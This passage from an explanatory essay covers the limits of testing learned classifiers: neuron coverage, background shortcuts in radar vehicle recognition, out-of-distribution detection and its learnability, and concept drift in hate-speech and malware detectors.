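| 1 | yes | no | yes | fire |
| 2 | no | no | yes | hold |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | fire |
| 4 | yes | no | no | hold |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in speed, tests 2 and 3 only in descent, and tests 1 and 4 only in the reply. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", test 1 would give "hold" and expose the mistake. Ten conditions usually need about 11 such tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. If a statement never runs during testing, an engineer can read it, work out what it is for, and either write a test for it or delete it.

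Testers learn almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage. The program does the same multiplications for every picture, so a single picture can run nearly every line. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one of the network's internal units, and a test covers it if the neuron's output rises above a chosen threshold. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

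It is hard to know what to do about the remaining neurons, because nobody can tell by inspecting one what kind of picture would activate it or whether that matters. Bensalem and colleagues similarly object that neurons lack the clear meanings that a program's variables have, so covering them may be unrelated to the property under test.

The studies mostly support this. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) examined five networks on four image datasets in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault, because a hundred misread images of the digit seven may have a single cause. With natural images, they found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of faults it exposed. Most earlier evidence in favour of coverage came from adversarial examples, and *Structural Coverage Criteria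 for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already argued that those faults were probably found because of the adversarial search rather than coverage.

More elaborate measures have other problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a leading one, NLC, which is based on how much neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Adding tests can lower NLC. For example, a neuron with outputs of +10 and −10 has a variance of 100, but two further tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. NLC's designers avoid this by counting only tests that raise the total, but the result then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in the review's experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to judge when they have done enough.

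In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested coverage measures for language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs that merely contained noise. The measures were better at detecting variety, tracking the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the range of categories in 30.

So coverage may help a tester notice that a test set is repetitive, but there are easier ways to do that. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had more success with a measure that doesn't use the network under test. They used a separate trained network to turn each image into a vector, then calculated the volume that the vectors span, which is close to zero for a set of near-copies. Image sets with a larger volume tended to expose more faults.

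Kim and colleagues defend coverage by pointing out that it differs from fault-finding in ordinary software too, since a test that triggers a bug may run very little of the code. This is a fair point, so the missing correlation doesn't settle whether neuron coverage is useful. The more serious weakness is that engineers can't use a gap in neuron coverage to decide which test to write next, as they can with a gap in MC/DC.

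### Recognising a vehicle by the ground around it

A model can also pass a large test for the wrong reason. In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the collected examples but is not part of the target concept. No documented experiment supports the popular story about an army's network that was supposed to find tanks but learned to tell sunny from cloudy weather. Radar target recognition provides a real case with published numbers.

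In the late 1990s, two US military research bodies released MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes received along a flight path into a picture of the ground. In the standard test, researchers train a network on images taken at a downward angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on 3,671 of these images. It classified 99.1% of 3,203 test images correctly, making about 29 errors. If the test images were a random sample of future images, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.2%.

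Shaya then blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every 128 × 128 image, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide border of ground with no vehicle in it. After retraining on these images, the network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

This shows that the ground in MSTAR images can be used to identify the vehicle, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues investigated that in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2020). They trained a network on whole images, then blacked out parts of the test images. Its accuracy was 98% on whole images, 27% with the vehicle hidden, and 33% with the ground hidden but the vehicle and its radar shadow visible.

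The results differ widely between vehicles, which the totals don't show. The network recognised every whole image of the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier. It recognised 70% of them from the ground alone, but only 6% from the vehicle alone. For the ZSU, an air-defence vehicle, it recognised 99% of images from the vehicle alone.

Some of the drop may have come from the black patches, since the training images contained none. Belloni and colleagues suspect that the network defaulted to "ZIL", a type of truck, when its confidence was low. That would make the 97% score for ZILs from the ground alone much less impressive. Shaya's method avoids this problem by using the same masks in training and testing, so the two experiments are more convincing together than either alone.

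A network can learn to recognise the MSTAR vehicles from the vehicles themselves. When Shaya trained on only the central 64 × 64 pixels, accuracy was 98.5%. That square includes some ground, but an earlier study that Shaya cites got 97.2% with masks that followed the vehicle's outline. Ordinary training on MSTAR doesn't favour the vehicle over the ground, because using either lowers the loss.

Radar researchers warned about the shared background as early as 2004, but MSTAR remained the field's main benchmark. Researchers still only partly understand why the ground is so informative. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that one factor is the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground, which follows similar patterns in the training and test images. Varying this relative brightness at random reduced the ground's influence, but large models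 still learned the ground's texture. The way the military collected the images might explain the rest, but those details are not public.

### What happened on new ground

ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection, has images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Its creators hoped to avoid MSTAR's problem, but Shaya found the same shortcut in it. When the test images came from the same scenes as the training images, a network that received only the background identified the vehicle type correctly 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

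The collection's official scene-change test is harder. Networks train on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, and then have to recognise the same types of vehicle in a factory area, a city and woodland. These were Shaya's results:

| What the network received | Held-out images, training scenes | Images from new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
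| Vehicle and the ground close to it | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The background helps the network in familiar scenes, but in new scenes removing most of it raises accuracy by eight points. A developer who saw only the first column would think the network was nearly ready for use.

Those eight points are a small part of a 74-point loss, so this experiment doesn't show that the background explains all of it. Shaya kept an 80-pixel-wide square around each vehicle, but the median box around a vehicle was 45 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of a typical square was still ground. The vehicles themselves may also look different on radar in a new setting, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

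Pretraining on more radar data did not help. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points above the network pretrained on photographs. Its accuracy on whole images in familiar scenes was about the same, so the usual score would not have revealed its heavier use of the background. In the new scenes, its accuracy was 16.8%. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) likewise reports that current radar models tend to focus on background clutter and do much worse on unfamiliar backgrounds, and it proposes a way to train a model to separate objects from the background.

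### Tests designed to expose shortcuts

Collecting test data at other sites revealed these problems, which more images from the same field would not have done. It is also the most direct remedy, provided that testers count sites as well as images. If a classifier does well at three new sites picked at random, the 95% upper bound on the share of sites where it would do badly is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, no matter how many images the team took at each. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 sites without a failure. Few developers will visit that many, so they should at least report how many they visited.

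Subgroup tests address the shortage of rare cases in a random sample. If 1% of vehicles are buses, 3,000 random pictures include only about 30 buses. Getting the upper bound on the error rate for buses down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 buses, or 300,000 random pictures. Testers need far fewer pictures if they look for buses specifically and weight the results afterwards. But the number of subgroups grows quickly. Ten vehicle types, five scenes and four viewing angles make 200 combinations, and 3,000 tests spread evenly over them leave 15 for each. Even with no errors, the bound for each combination is 18%.

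Another of Shaya's experiments shows that a mediocre overall score can hide very poor recognition of some vehicle types. The network trained on 30 vehicle types at viewing angles of 15° and 60°, and on ten further types at 15° only. At 60°, it recognised 68.6% of the images of the first 30 types but only 9.0% of the images of the other ten, which was worse than the 22.4% it scored when it had trained on no vehicles at 60°. It labelled 89.5% of the images of the ten types as one of the 30, probably because it had learned that anything seen from 60° must be one of those.

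In a counterfactual edit, testers change one feature of an input and leave the rest alone. For example, they might delete a rule from a content policy or move a vehicle onto different ground, then check whether the system's verdict changes. Shaya cites a study in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50% and 60% when researchers swapped the background of the test images. Such edits are attractive because testers can know the right answer in advance. A tank moved to another field is still a tank, for example, so the edited image needs no new label.

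Editing an image can itself introduce a clue. The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always centred, so the position of a blanked-out square could have helped the network identify the vehicle. Shaya tested this by training a network on the outline of the square alone, with no radar image. It scored 5.2%, about twice the rate for guessing but far below the 63.3% from the background. Without this test, the masks could have been the explanation for the whole result.

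Edits also require someone to suspect the right feature. Adversarial search needs less foresight, because a program adjusts inputs until the model fails. It can find in minutes a failure that random sampling might miss in a million tests. It can't supply an error rate, though, since the number of failures it finds depends mostly on how long it runs. It can also concentrate on inputs that would never occur in practice. Kim and colleagues warn that a test set of only adversarial examples may miss ordinary borderline cases that no attack would generate.

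Testers have to keep the hard cases they sought out separate from the random sample they use to estimate the error rate. Mixing the two spoils the estimate, because the 3/n bound applies only to inputs that nobody selected for difficulty. If the developers retrain the model on the failures, as they usually should, the 3,000 clean results do not carry over to the new version.

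## Inputs unlike the training data

Random tests can bound a classifier's error rate only for inputs from the same source as the tests. Deployed classifiers also receive kinds of input that nobody collected. An input is out of distribution if the process that produced the training data would never or almost never produce that kind of input. For a recogniser trained on tanks, lorries and buses in dry open country, a tank in snow and a combine harvester are both out of distribution.

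A good recogniser should still label the snowy tank correctly. The harvester has no correct label among "tank", "lorry" and "bus", so the most useful output would be a warning.

### Predicting the response

Suppose a farm buys a delivery robot of a type that did not exist when engineers designed the mine with the 150 kg trigger. An engineer can weigh the robot to find out whether it would set off the mine. At 90 kg it would not, but it would if it were carrying 100 kg of animal feed. If the robot has not been built yet, the engineer can use its planned weight. The rule may give a bad result, as the Patriot criteria did for a landing Tornado, but an engineer can work out that result beforehand.

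The recogniser also gives a definite answer for the harvester. Its last step, called softmax, turns a score for each class into probabilities that add up to 1, so one class nearly always has the highest probability. Finding out which one requires running the model on a photograph. A photograph from another side may give a different answer, and the harvester's length and weight don't help predict it.

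### How detectors score an input

Developers can add a detector that scores each input and issues a warning if the score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. They usually have only familiar examples to set the cut-off with, so they often choose one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs kept out of training.

The simplest detector flags an input when the network's highest softmax probability is below a cut-off. Suppose a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gives an image scores of 1, 5 and 0. The probability of "cat" is e^5 / (e^1 + e^5 + e^0), or about 0.98. With scores of 1, 2 and 0, it is about 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.9, the detector accepts the first image and flags the second.

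Another kind of detector measures distance in feature space. Just before computing its final scores, the network produces a list of numbers for the image, called features. Training images of the same class tend to form a cluster. The detector calculates the mean μ of each cluster and a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary, separately and together. For an image with features z, it then finds the cluster with the smallest value of

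(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The matrix makes a departure count for more in a feature that normally varies little. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 4, an image 4 units from the mean in the first feature has a squared distance of 16, while an image 4 units away in the second has a squared distance of 1.

Developers train a separate density model, which does not need a classifier, to estimate p(x), the probability density of input x under the training distribution. They then flag inputs with low p(x).

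### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these scores measures whether an input came from a different source. The softmax probability measures how certain the network is about which of its classes applies, and feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. An unfamiliar input can produce a confident answer and ordinary features, so both scores can miss it.

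Their clearest demonstration used a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with about 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC here is the probability that the score ranks a random dog above a random familiar image.

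Because a test with only three classes is easy to criticize, Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They paired each network with three collections of unfamiliar images and, for each pair, trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector has that advantage, yet on the harder collections even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, but it would also need examples of the unfamiliar images.

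Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because a distance includes many features irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Keeping only the directions that best distinguished a given unfamiliar collection raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. In one network, however, the best directions for one collection made the detector worse on the other two, so a developer can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what kind of unfamiliar inputs will appear.

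Softmax detectors can reject familiar images and accept unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network may divide its probability between two correct labels, and the detector may then flag a familiar picture as unfamiliar. The networks' confidence was as high for unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as for ordinary ImageNet photographs. With cut-offs that accepted 95% of familiar images, detectors based on the final scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks.

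Suppose one input in 100 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags at most 40% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags at most 40 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. More than nine out of ten warnings are false, and the detector misses at least 60 of the unfamiliar inputs.

Text detectors did no better. Li and colleagues tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, with 96.3% accuracy on familiar data. At the same kind of cut-off, detectors accepted over 92% of examples from one unfamiliar collection and over 95% from another. A detector that accepted 95% of inputs at random would do about as well. The second collection involves the same task as the training data, so the model's confidence on it may be justified. Still, a content platform could not rely on such a detector to detect a new kind of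 post.

A detector based on a density model of familiar inputs can give two inputs the same score even when one is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs −1 and 1 have the same density under the familiar curve, so the detector gives them the same score. But 1 is equally likely to come from either source, while −1 is about 55 times more likely to come from the familiar one.

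A perfect density model of the familiar inputs has an AUROC of about 0.86 in this example. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks inputs by how large they are and reaches 0.92. Li and colleagues also found, using real features, that detection steadily improved as they made a density model fit the familiar images less well.

### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

One remedy is to include some unfamiliar inputs in training. In outlier exposure, developers train the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it receives an image from an unrelated collection. This improved detection of new kinds of object in most tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar kinds of object in altered conditions. A recogniser trained this way may be more likely to flag the harvester but less likely to recognise the tank in snow.

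Developers can also add a class called "other". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class works if developers can guess roughly what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

### When detection is provably possible

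These experiments don't show whether a better method exists. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied learners that receive only familiar examples. They call detection learnable for a stated set of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar sources if a single learner approaches the best available rule for every pair as it receives more examples.

If the set contains every possible pair of sources, detection is not learnable for any family of rules that differ in what they flag, because the two sources can overlap. If both can produce the same blurred picture, whether to flag it depends on how often each source produces it, and the familiar examples contain no information about the other source.

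Ruling out overlap is not enough. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- The family of rules has limited complexity, in the technical sense of a finite VC dimension. This is generally true of neural networks of a fixed design.
- For every input, at least one rule in the family would flag it.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a rule can accept.

For fully connected neural networks and sources that don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition in principle, but there are so many possible pictures that the theorem offers little practical reassurance.

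A more realistic result assumes that the inputs are bounded and that there are finitely many possible familiar sources. Detection is then learnable if and only if a single rule can perform close to the best possible both on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) obtained more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. Uniform learnability means that a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every pair of sources in the set. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner always stops with a good detector, but the number of examples it will need isn't known in advance.

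| What the developer can assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The sources do not overlap | No | No |
| The sources are more than a known distance apart | Yes | If the familiar inputs also fit within a known diameter |
| No overlap, and the density of one source changes no faster than a known limit | Yes | If the familiar inputs also fit within a known diameter |
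| No overlap, and the familiar inputs have a continuous distribution over a convex region | Yes | No, if there are two or more measured quantities |

The first row shows that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no learner can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). When α is 10%, this bound is 9%, only one percentage point below the error rate of a detector that accepts every input.

If the sources are more than a distance τ apart, the learner in the second row accepts any input within τ of a training example. It can never accept an unfamiliar input, and it accepts more of the familiar ones as training examples accumulate.

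But the developer has to know τ and measure distance in a way that makes the assumption true. Measured in pixels, a passing cloud would be a bigger change than a child in the road. Feature distance failed for the dogs because the network mapped them close to the cats. Fang and colleagues expect detection to be learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style, but a civilian excavator on tracks may not differ clearly from a tank in either.

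### Comparison with a range check

When only one quantity is measured, the detector for a convex region is a range check that accepts anything between the smallest and largest values in the examples. This one-dimensional case is uniformly learnable. With 95% confidence, a range taken from about 740 random readings will reject at most 1% of later readings from the same source. The chance that all 740 readings miss the top 0.5% of the source's values is 0.995^740, or about 2.5%. The chance of missing the bottom 0.5% is the same, so the chance of missing either is at most about 5%.

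More often, engineers set the range from the conditions they have tested. If they tested a fuze between −20°C and 50°C, a thermometer can show when it is outside those limits. The warning has an exact meaning, and testers can check it at both limits. But a temperature within the range doesn't establish that the object on the plate is familiar. A range check on the Tornado's speed and altitude would probably have found nothing unusual.

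Developers can use range checks with learned systems too, if they can measure a quantity that affects accuracy. Shaya tested one such quantity, the radar's downward angle, using training sets of equal size. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on held-out images from that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Training on more angles without adding images did not help.

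Shaya therefore suggests comparing the angle of each image with the nearest training angle for every candidate vehicle type, and sending the image to an analyst if the difference is large. The radar operator already knows the angle, so the check does not depend on the network's confidence. It could catch the cases where the network mistook a vehicle type it had not trained on at 60° for one it had trained on at that angle.

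An angle check would not have caught the failure in new scenes, because the training and test images covered the same four angles and every image would have passed. There is no single measurement of how unfamiliar the ground is. Cheng and colleagues' monitor warned when a steering network's activations left their training ranges. This is a range check, but the quantities it checks are learned, and it can miss an unfamiliar road for the same reason that feature distance missed the dogs.

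### New terrain, weather and viewing angles

The ATRNet-STAR collection allows a broader comparison of what happens when conditions change. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, trained and tested ten classifiers with one condition different between training and testing. These are the results for three of them:

| Change between training and testing | ConvNeXt | HDANet | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|
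| None | 96.0% | 89.1% | 96.4% |
| Different radar band | 88.4% | 79.5% | 89.2% |
| From open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 33.6% | 19.5% |
| From a downward angle of 15° to 60° | 21.3% | 12.3% | 20.5% |
| From a 60° range of directions around the vehicle to the other 300° | 21.1% | 16.4% | 26.4% |

In these tests, accuracy in familiar conditions did not predict accuracy in unfamiliar ones. HDANet is the weakest of the three models in familiar conditions but by far the best in new scenes, perhaps because it is also trained to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. In woodland it scored 27.6%, while SARATR-X scored 2.7%, about the same as random guessing among 40 types. Liu and colleagues report finding no good method for handling changes of scene and angle.

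According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, even a fairly small change in angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect the radar most strongly. This explains why accuracy falls at unfamiliar angles, but the size of the fall is harder to predict. In Shaya's tests with a 15° gap, accuracy ranged from 37% to 73%, depending on which angles were used for training and which for testing.

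ATRNet-STAR provides no evidence about rain or snow, because the team collected its images in dry weather. There is one widely repeated figure from military use. The Kyiv Independent relays Bloomberg's report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the AI of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, managed about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. Those numbers date from early 2024, and current models may do much better. Maven still includes automated target recognition, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

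More recent evidence about drones is less specific. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) drew on interviews with American and Ukrainian experts and found that autonomy was improving but still required significant involvement from pilots. Poor recognition in unfamiliar conditions could explain this, but pilots may also be needed for navigation, communications or legal reasons.

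### Deliberate deception

An enemy can create unfamiliar inputs on purpose, for example by covering a vehicle, changing its outline or painting a pattern on it. Researchers have used adversarial search to find patterns that still mislead image recognisers after being printed and photographed. An enemy with a copy of the model can run such a search privately, and one without a copy can test disguises in the field and watch how the weapon responds.

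The designer of a learned recogniser, unlike the designer of a naval mine, has no list of quantities that an enemy must imitate or suppress, and so can't easily predict which disguises would work. The enemy has no such list either, but needs to find only one disguise that works, while the designer has to guard against all of them.

Out-of-distribution detectors offer limited protection against decoys and disguises. They may flag a crude disguise, but a good decoy is built to resemble a familiar target, so its features should fall inside that target's cluster. A vehicle that passes for bushes should also look ordinary if the training data included bushes. In both cases the detector can correctly classify the input as familiar, and the recogniser will still misidentify the object.

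### Whether larger models solve the problem

The best reply to this evidence is that many of the networks were small or trained on narrow data. A dataset of billions of varied images probably includes snow, woodland and combine harvesters, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar to a model trained on it. Training on such varied data also favors learning the difference between a cat and a dog.

Li and colleagues compared 54 models and confirmed that larger ones with broader pretraining were generally better at detection. But progress on the hardest ImageNet comparison was slow. Even with DINOv2, a large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error was still above 5%, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle.

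In radar, SARATR-X was the best or second-best classifier in most of Liu and colleagues' tests, but its pretraining did not solve the problem of a change of scene. It learned from only about 180,000 images, so its failure is weak evidence of what a much larger model could do. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of video from the war. At one frame per second, that would be 1.8 billion images, 10,000 times as many, although neighbouring frames are often nearly identical. A model trained on them would probably cope better with snow, mud and smoke in Ukraine, but that would not show how well it could recognise vehicles in a desert or a jungle.

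Current evidence gives reason to expect that failures will become rarer, but it does not show that they will become predictable. In Liu and colleagues' tests on new scenes, SARATR-X beat ConvNeXt by 19.5% to 16.5%. When Shaya repeated the comparison with a different training recipe, ConvNeXt won by 22.8% to 16.8%. If training details can change which model does better, an engineer has little basis for predicting how either will handle a particular vehicle in a particular wood.

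Larger training sets also make it harder to say what counts as unfamiliar. Someone can describe MSTAR's conditions on a page, which a commander can compare with the terrain ahead, but nobody can write such a description for billions of images from the internet. Testers who want to measure how often a model trained on those images fails on unfamiliar inputs can't choose their tests at random, because they lack a source that produces unfamiliar inputs in the same proportions as the model will encounter them.

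## When the world or the definition changes

A platform that installs a hate speech classifier in January will be running it on different posts by December, and may have rewritten its content policy. The error rate that testers measured in January may no longer hold, even if no single post looks unusual. The error rate of a mine's trigger can also change as its spring weakens and heavier vehicles appear on the road, but an engineer can test the spring and weigh the vehicles.

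### Three kinds of change

Let x be a post and y its correct label, 1 if it violates the content policy and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of receiving a given post with a given label is

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y given x).

P(x) describes what people post, and P(y given x) is the probability that a given post counts as a violation. Three things can change:

- **The inputs.** During an election, users write more about politics. P(x) changes, but each post still deserves the label it would have had before.
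- **How common the target is.** A harassment campaign ends, and the share of posts that violate the policy falls from 5% to 0.5%. The remaining violations look the same as before.
- **What counts as the target.** The platform bans a kind of joke that it used to allow, or an ordinary word becomes an insult. P(y given x) changes, even if people go on writing exactly the same posts.

These changes overlap, because when violations become rarer, an ambiguous post also becomes less likely to be one. If such a post had an 80% chance of being a violation when 5% of posts were violations, its chance falls to about 28% when only 0.5% are. A classifier trained at the old rate will still give it a score of 0.8.

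*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y), and "real drift" for a change in P(y given x). According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), other researchers reserve "concept drift" for a change in P(y given x). The narrower sense is more useful here because a change in the correct labels needs a different remedy from a change in the posts.

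### When violations become rarer

Consider a classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of other posts. Its precision is the share of flagged posts that really are violations. These are its results on 100,000 posts:

| | 5% of posts violate | 0.5% of posts violate |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 4,750 | 475 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 950 | 995 |
| Precision | 83% | 32% |

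At the lower violation rate, two out of three flagged posts are innocent, although the classifier is no worse at telling violations from other posts. To get back to 83% precision, the developers would have to cut the share of innocent posts it flags from 1% to about 0.1%.

Hand-specified signatures have the same problem. If tanks stop using a road but tractors keep using it, a larger share of the mine's victims will be farmers.

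### Malware detectors over ten years

The clearest evidence of how classifiers age comes from malware detection, because researchers can usually find out when a program first appeared. In 2018, published detectors for Android malware scored up to 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of malware caught and has a maximum of 1. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that many such scores were inflated. Some researchers had ignored dates when splitting their data, so a detector could learn from apps newer than the ones it was tested on. Others had used an unrealistic proportion of malware, which distorts precision. The paper introduced a testing framework that rules out both mistakes and used it to evaluate three detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

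Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, extended the period to 2013–2025, with about a million apps and a gap in 2015. They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, keeping back the last month of each year for testing. These are the results for LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees:

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
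| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector missed far more malware but did not flag more harmless apps. Haque and colleagues think this is because harmless apps behave more consistently over time. Malware writers have a reason to change whatever a detector recognises.

The decline was uneven. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered in 2019–2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. On another dataset, the same kind of model trained on apps from 2012 scored 86% on apps from 2013, 67% on those from 2014 and 68% on those from 2015–2018. A developer therefore can't tell from a detector's age alone when it will stop being accurate enough to use.

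Some of the labels also changed. Haque and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. When they checked again later, 5.2% of the malware from 2017 counted as harmless, compared with less than 1% for most other years. A detector that labeled those apps harmless may have been right, but there are far too few of them to explain a miss rate of about 50%.

No antivirus company would leave a detector unchanged for ten years, so tests over shorter periods are more realistic. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested three detectors on malware from June 2023 to December 2024. Between the oldest and newest quarters of the test samples, F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.905 for one established detector, from 0.932 to 0.898 for another, and from 0.968 to 0.951 for the paper's own system. *DRIFT* (2026) examined detectors for the web addresses that some malware generates automatically, and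 found that even models trained on data up to 2023 got much worse within one or two years.

### Hate speech from 2017 to 2022

*HALTT* (2026), which describes a dictionary of hateful terms spanning more than a century, cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which hate speech classifiers performed much worse on posts written long before or after their training data.

A more recent study, *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), asked 20 language models whether Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 were hateful. GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. This drop is harder to interpret because the models with known training cut-offs had data from 2021 or later, so the study doesn't test how an old model handles new posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely too much on older associations between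 words, for which they have more evidence.

Much of the fall could have a simpler cause, which is that hateful posts became less common. One small model in the study, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post. If it labelled every post as not hateful, its other scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. A classifier that caught 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 30% of the others would have matched GPT-4o's scores for 2017. With the same two rates, its F1 on hateful posts would have dropped to 0.63 by 2022, most of the way to 0.60. A comparison between years should therefore report the share of violations caught and the share of other posts wrongly flagged, since neither depends directly on how common violations are.

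### New words, new rules and users who adapt

Slang can change either the posts or their correct labels. A newly coined word changes the posts. "Gammon", one of Di Bonaventura and colleagues' examples, is an old word for ham that became a political insult in Britain, so a sentence containing it may now need a different label than it once did.

The team tested new words separately, using 341 pairs of sentences. In each pair, the second sentence replaced one word with a recent coinage that kept the meaning the same. GPT-4o classified the two sentences differently in 9.4% of pairs, and Perspective API, a commercial classifier, did so in 2.9%. Several models never did, but most of those gave every sentence the same label. Like the test of reordering a policy's rules, this check does not require knowing whether a sentence is hateful.

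A new content policy is easier to handle in one respect, since the platform knows when it takes effect. But some of the old labels are now wrong, including those in the test set. Suppose the new policy changes the correct label for 2% of the posts in the test set. Against the old labels, a classifier that follows the new policy perfectly will score 98%, and one that follows the old policy perfectly will score 100%. Developers who forget to relabel the test set will choose the wrong classifier. A classifier that reads a written policy may only need the text to be edited, if its verdicts follow the edit.

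Users also respond to the classifier itself. When a platform removes posts with a certain wording, people who want to convey the same message look for another wording. Tests run before launch can't include these reworded posts. The malware results suggest that missed violations will increase, with little change in wrong flags.

The people who supply fresh labels may also change how they judge. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites research showing that judgments of abusive language shift between labelling sessions. A platform can check for this by mixing old posts in with the new ones. If labellers now judge the old posts differently under the same policy, then the labelling or what people find offensive has changed, not what users are writing.

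### Lists of known images

Hash matching becomes outdated in a different way because it relies on a list of known harmful images. Each entry always refers to the same image, but the list lacks new images until they are found and added. If 1,000 new illegal images appear each week and each takes four weeks to find and list, about 4,000 are circulating unlisted at any time.

Antivirus companies have the same difficulty with signatures of known malware. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) cite a count of about 450,000 new malware samples a day. They note that signatures give stable results for known malware but fail on slightly modified versions, so companies often add a learned detector.

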